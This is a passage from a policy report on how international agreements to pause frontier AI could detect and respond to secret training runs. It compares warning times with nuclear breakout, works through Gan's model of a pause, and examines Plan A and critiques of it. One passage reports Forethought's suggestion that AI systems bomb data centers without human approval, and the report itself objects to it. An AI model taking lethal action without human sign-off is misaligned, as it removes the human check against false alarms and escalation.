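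For runs of 10^26 FLOP, nearly all detections would come on the first day, with about four days of the run left at Colossus 2 and almost eight weeks left at the smaller site. A run of 10^24 FLOP at Colossus 2 would be more likely than not to finish unnoticed. The operator would break the treaty well before the disguised run ended, because the extra computing counts towards the limit.

A site meter is too slow for the treaty's lower limits at the largest data centers. Colossus 2 could pass either limit before the meter finished its first five-minute reading. Only sensors on the chips could react in time, and even with a three-second delay, no inspector could intervene. Limits that low can work only if the hardware enforces them or if large sites need permission to do any training.

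The sensors are much faster than nuclear inspections. Inspectors took five days to notice the rearranged cascades at Fordow. But they could see what had changed, while power readings only give grounds for suspicion. Someone still has to establish that the site is training a model and that the training run is too large, and the energy readings help little with the second.

People may offer the best chance of an earlier warning. Planning a major training run takes far longer than seven hours, and some of the staff who prepare the data and software are likely to know what it is for. A whistleblower or an intelligence agency could report the plan before the chips drew any unusual power. The same sources might expose the one run in eight that a site meter would probably never catch. However, no experiment can measure how often they would detect a run, and a government could reduce the risk of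 a leak by limiting the project to a few loyal people.

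## How much warning time would an AI agreement need?

An AI agreement needs enough warning for other governments to confirm a violation, choose a response and carry it out before the violator reaches its goal. Nobody has established how long that is. One proposal aims for at least two to three years between the start of a violation and a dangerous model. In Gan's model of a pause, cooperation breaks down if a violator could catch up with its rival in less than about seven months, but that figure depends on invented values for what each country stands to gain.

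### From alarm to action

As with uranium, the response window is the breakout time minus the detection time. Confirming a violation, deciding how to respond and acting all have to fit into that window. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment of the START nuclear arms treaty that similarly distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

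Suppose a government secretly starts a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at Colossus 2, which would take about 13 days. A power meter detects the run after one day, leaving a response window of 12 days. Suppose also, with figures invented for illustration, that inspectors then need four days to confirm the violation, governments need seven to agree on a response, and shutting down the site takes two. These steps take 13 days in total, so the site shuts down a day after the run has finished. Even with instant detection, the shutdown would only coincide with the end of the run, so faster decisions would help this agreement more than better sensors would.

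Governments could also respond as they do in Gan's model, by resuming their own AI development so that the violator gains no lasting lead. This requires no access to the violator's data centers, but it ends the pause.

A state might withdraw from the agreement openly, in which case the other members wouldn't need to detect its departure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the notice period should at least be long enough for the remaining members to stay ahead of the state that leaves. It compares that period with the time needed to build a data center for a leading training run. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months, and the fastest completed site took about four. A four-month notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

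The time it takes to build a large data center is a useful guide to warning time only if the agreement leaves its members without any. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets members keep their chips, so a state could prepare its data and software during the notice period and start training the day the period ended.

### A breakout-time target for AI

A September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong proposes designing an AI pause the way negotiators designed the 2015 Iran deal. Governments would choose a breakout time for AI, then work backwards to determine the models and chips each country may keep.

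The essay's author prefers this to freezing companies at their present level, banning specific capabilities or setting a fixed cap on chips or FLOP. A harmless model can still leave a violator close to building a dangerous one, much as uranium enriched to 60% left Iran days from weapons-grade material. The author considers a model dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or could help people carry out biological attacks.

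An agreement should aim for an estimated warning time of at least two to three years. The author wants to be confident that the true figure is at least one year, because institutions are slow and many hold their top-level meetings only once a year, but admits that this minimum is somewhat arbitrary. The extra time is a margin for error. If an estimate of three years turned out to be one, there would still be time to react, but an estimate of one year could turn out to be four months.

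The margin is wide because AI models help researchers build better AI models. The author therefore expects going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous model to take less time than going from 60% to 80%. If the earlier step took ten months and the later one took five, a pause that allowed models at the 60% level would have a breakout time of 15 months. Allowing models at the 80% level would cut that to five months.

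Enrichment also speeds up towards the end, but not because the centrifuges get faster. A stock of enriched uranium reduces the work that remains, by an amount analysts can calculate exactly. A better AI model may both reduce the remaining work and speed up the people doing it, by an amount nobody can calculate in advance. The essay includes no measurement of this effect. Gan's model also includes the effect. In it, the first half of the progress from automated programming to AI that outperforms the best human scientists takes 15 months and the second half takes three, but those numbers are also assumptions.

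In September 2026, the author believed that leading companies were one to two years from self-improving AI. A breakout time of two to three years was therefore already hard to achieve without deleting existing models, and the author suggested destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

Deleting them would have a limited effect, because anyone could still start from the best published models, which the author estimated to be six to eight months behind. The two estimates add up to 18 to 32 months to self-improving AI at the industry's current pace, which barely reaches the target. A single violator would probably work more slowly than the whole industry, and limits on chips would slow it further. The author suggests, purely as an illustration, that a pause allowing GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one allowing the older Fable 5.0 and twice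 as many chips.

Inspectors would also find it hard to verify that a government had deleted a model's weights, because the government could not easily prove that it kept no copy. When Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, inspectors could weigh what remained.

### Why a pause can run out of time

A breakout time that is long enough at the start of a pause may later become too short. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but keep building data centers. If the follower secretly resumed development while the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up.

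Catching up takes twice as long as the original lead because the follower gets most of its early progress, 81% in the model, from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less left to learn and must rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

- G is the gap in capability between the two countries.
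- a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research.
- δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader.

The follower's research speeds up as it builds data centers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. After two years of the pause, a is four times as large. If the catch-up time starts at 12 months, it falls to about five months in the simplified formula and 5.74 months in the full model, although the gap between the two countries has not changed.

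Gan next calculates how much monitoring would deter the follower. In arbitrary units, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that holds, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 from an open race. A violator caught in time ends up in the open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%.

Evidence of cheating turns up at random, as in the earlier formula for inspectors' visits:

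chance of detection in time = 1 − e^(−mw)

Here m is the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if someone were cheating, and w is the period during which a finding would still be useful. If the other country can restart immediately, w equals the catch-up time. Gan calls w the "response window", but it begins when the cheating starts, not when someone detects it. A 32% chance of detection requires m × w to be at least 0.383, so halving the catch-up time doubles the rate of findings needed.

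Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 units for every unit of m. The pause is worth 1.5 units more than a race, so neither country would accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter than this, enough monitoring to deter cheating reduces each country's payoff by more than the pause adds.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed (m) | Would both countries pay? |
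|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | no |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, about halfway through a planned 36-month pause.

Halving the cost of monitoring would shrink the critical window to 3.45 months and extend the period in which cooperation is possible through month 31.8. The agreement would not necessarily fail after that, because only about four months of the pause would remain. The leader would restart on schedule before a violator could catch up, so this part of the model no longer applies. Doubling the cost would lengthen the critical window to 13.79 months, which is longer than the catch-up time on the first day, so the agreement could never begin.

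Slow responses also shorten the agreement, by about four months for each month of delay. If the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, cooperation ends at month 14.8 instead of 18.9. If it needs two, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

A fixed deadline for detection also becomes inadequate as the pause continues. A system that takes ten months to detect a secret advance would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later, when the follower could catch up in 8.61 months.

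### What the model derives and what it assumes

Gan derives mathematically that if computing power keeps growing during a pause and nothing else changes, catch-up time must eventually fall below any fixed minimum. The result doesn't depend on how much each country values the pause, and it gives negotiators a good reason to look beyond the visible gap between two countries' models.

The dates are much less reliable. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the values of winning, losing and monitoring without evidence. Gan presents the results as illustrations, not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

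Changing the assumptions moves the end date a great deal:

| Change to the example | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to equal safety research | month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never possible |

A higher risk of catastrophe can delay cooperation but make it last longer. The main example uses fairly mild risks, but the scenario behind the rest of the model gives an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race. At that risk, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart in response to a violation, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat more believable, and cooperation becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk,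 the threat works from the beginning, but the pause is worth less and cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

Another assumption in the model is that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. But in the main example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to reach AI better than the best human scientists, at month 39.6. If all that matters is reaching that level first, the follower gains no decisive advantage by cheating.

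Monitoring in this model can also deter cheating without being likely to catch it. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. With the most monitoring that the two countries would pay for, the chance of catching a violator within 12 months is 49%. Raising that chance to 90% would cost each country about 5.2 units, more than three times what the pause is worth to it. Governments that saw a secret advance as a threat to their survival would presumably value the pause more and pay for better monitoring.

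### The five-year pause in Plan A

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a much longer pause as part of its Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centers throughout.

Published estimates of the warning time under Plan A range from more than a decade to one day, because they cover different routes. The longest is for the AI version of sneak-out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better AI systems.

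A breakout would be fastest at the declared data centers, which hold nearly all the chips. Plan A restricts improvements in AI software from about 2030 but lets computing power keep growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. By the plan's own estimate, ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year with 2030 computing power would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and as little as a day in 2040.

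The one-day figure is probably too short, because some research takes time however many chips are available. If 5% of the year's work were experiments that nobody could speed up, the explosion would still take at least 18 days. But that is close to the two weeks estimated for 2033, and governments would find it difficult to respond in either period.

Under Plan A, computing power grows by a factor of only 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034, compared with four in Gan's example. At those rates, research speed would take roughly three to nine years to rise as much as it does in the first 18.9 months of Gan's example, so the warning time might last through a five-year pause. However, Plan A also makes AI research public and lets China catch up with the leading companies, and in Gan's model closer rivals have less time to respond.

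Plan A is meant to make up for short warnings with a very fast response. Most American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and most Chinese ones would be in Canada, within America's. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one side broke the agreement, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centers.

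Forethought worries most about whether a government would do this. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between a race and a response that destroyed both countries' data centers. The United States might already have copied its improved models elsewhere, so China could give up its own data centers and still be behind. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

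As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would cut the decision time to almost nothing, but it would remove the chance to check whether the alarm was real. Harmless loads can look like training on a power meter, and an automatic strike on that kind of evidence could start the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

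*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing but gives them no procedure for making decisions. One of the plan's authors replied that even countries handling problems case by case would be better than no agreement. Even if so, case-by-case negotiation is slow, and a plan that provides two weeks of warning or less leaves little time for it.

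### No equivalent of 25 kilograms

Analysts who estimate nuclear breakout times agree on what the state is trying to make, though they disagree about many other things. Proposals for AI agreements differ on what a violator would be trying to make, so their warning times are hard to compare.

| Source | What the violator is trying to reach | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 essay | AI that improves itself or helps with biological attacks | at least 2 to 3 years, as a target |
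| Gan | the other country's paused level | 12 months at first, 5.74 after two years |
| Astral Codex Ten | an intelligence explosion, using hidden chips | more than 10 years |
| Forethought | an intelligence explosion, using declared data centers | about two weeks in 2033, as little as a day in 2040 |

The IAEA's 25 kg is a convention, and governments could also agree on a number of FLOP without knowing exactly where the danger begins. But 25 kg is roughly right for any bomb, whereas nobody can say with confidence how much training compute makes a model dangerous. The threshold could be anywhere between GPT-4's training run and one 10,000 times larger, which Belfield thinks possible by 2030, or there may be none in that range.

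Any agreed number would also go out of date, because the computing needed for a given AI capability has been falling by a factor of about three a year, unlike the separative work needed for a bomb. The table shows how this would affect a site with 100,000 chips if a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP at the start of an agreement.

| Years into the agreement | FLOP needed | Training time with 100,000 chips | Chips that would keep it at 29 days |
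|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29 days | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10 days | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 days | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1 day | 3,700 |

If governments needed a week to detect, confirm and stop a violation, they would have 22 days to spare at first. After one year, they would have about three days to spare, and after two years they would be too late, even if the site had added no chips.

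Better centrifuges also shortened the breakout time that the Iran deal's limits would give, but that took ten years, and inspectors could count the machines. A company can adopt a better training method without changing anything inspectors can see, because the method is only an idea.

### Keeping the warning time from shrinking

The September 2026 essay proposes adjustable limits. If someone leaked a training method 20% more efficient, the authority running the pause might order countries to delete the most capable permitted model and go back to the one before it. If someone published a forbidden model, the authority would reduce the number of chips anyone could hold.

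Adjusting the threshold would keep it from going out of date, but each adjustment would hurt some countries more than others, and a government that expected to lose could delay it. Negotiators could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a schedule in advance. Gan suggests a detection standard that becomes stricter over time, or an earlier end to the pause.

Limits on chips would help more directly. If computing power stopped growing in Gan's model, the catch-up time would be somewhat longer than 12 months and would no longer shrink during the pause. To offset better training methods as well, governments would have to remove about two-thirds of the remaining chips every year (last column of the table). Most of those chips would be serving customers, so the cost would rise quickly.

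Forethought leans towards a ban on new chips and chip factories, with AI improving slowly through better software. It argues that governments could easily allow more chips later, but would struggle to destroy valuable existing data centers. The main drawback is that improving AI through software is probably less safe than adding chips, because it may produce models whose reasoning people cannot read. Better software is also more likely than better hardware to leak to secret projects. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) accepts that a version of the plan based on limiting computing power might be easier to enforce.

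Governments could also restrict research into better training methods, as Scher and colleagues propose. Astral Codex Ten expects that some easy measures would slow this research, but warns that stopping it completely might require interventions that seem authoritarian. Once people could train a dangerous model on the kind of computers universities own, no government could check whether others were keeping an agreement. Plan A is therefore meant to finish its work within a decade or two.

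A short agreement might not be enough, however. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development. If training methods kept improving at the historical rate for five years, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train at the start would take about 4 × 10^23 by the end. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored, could train it in about two years.
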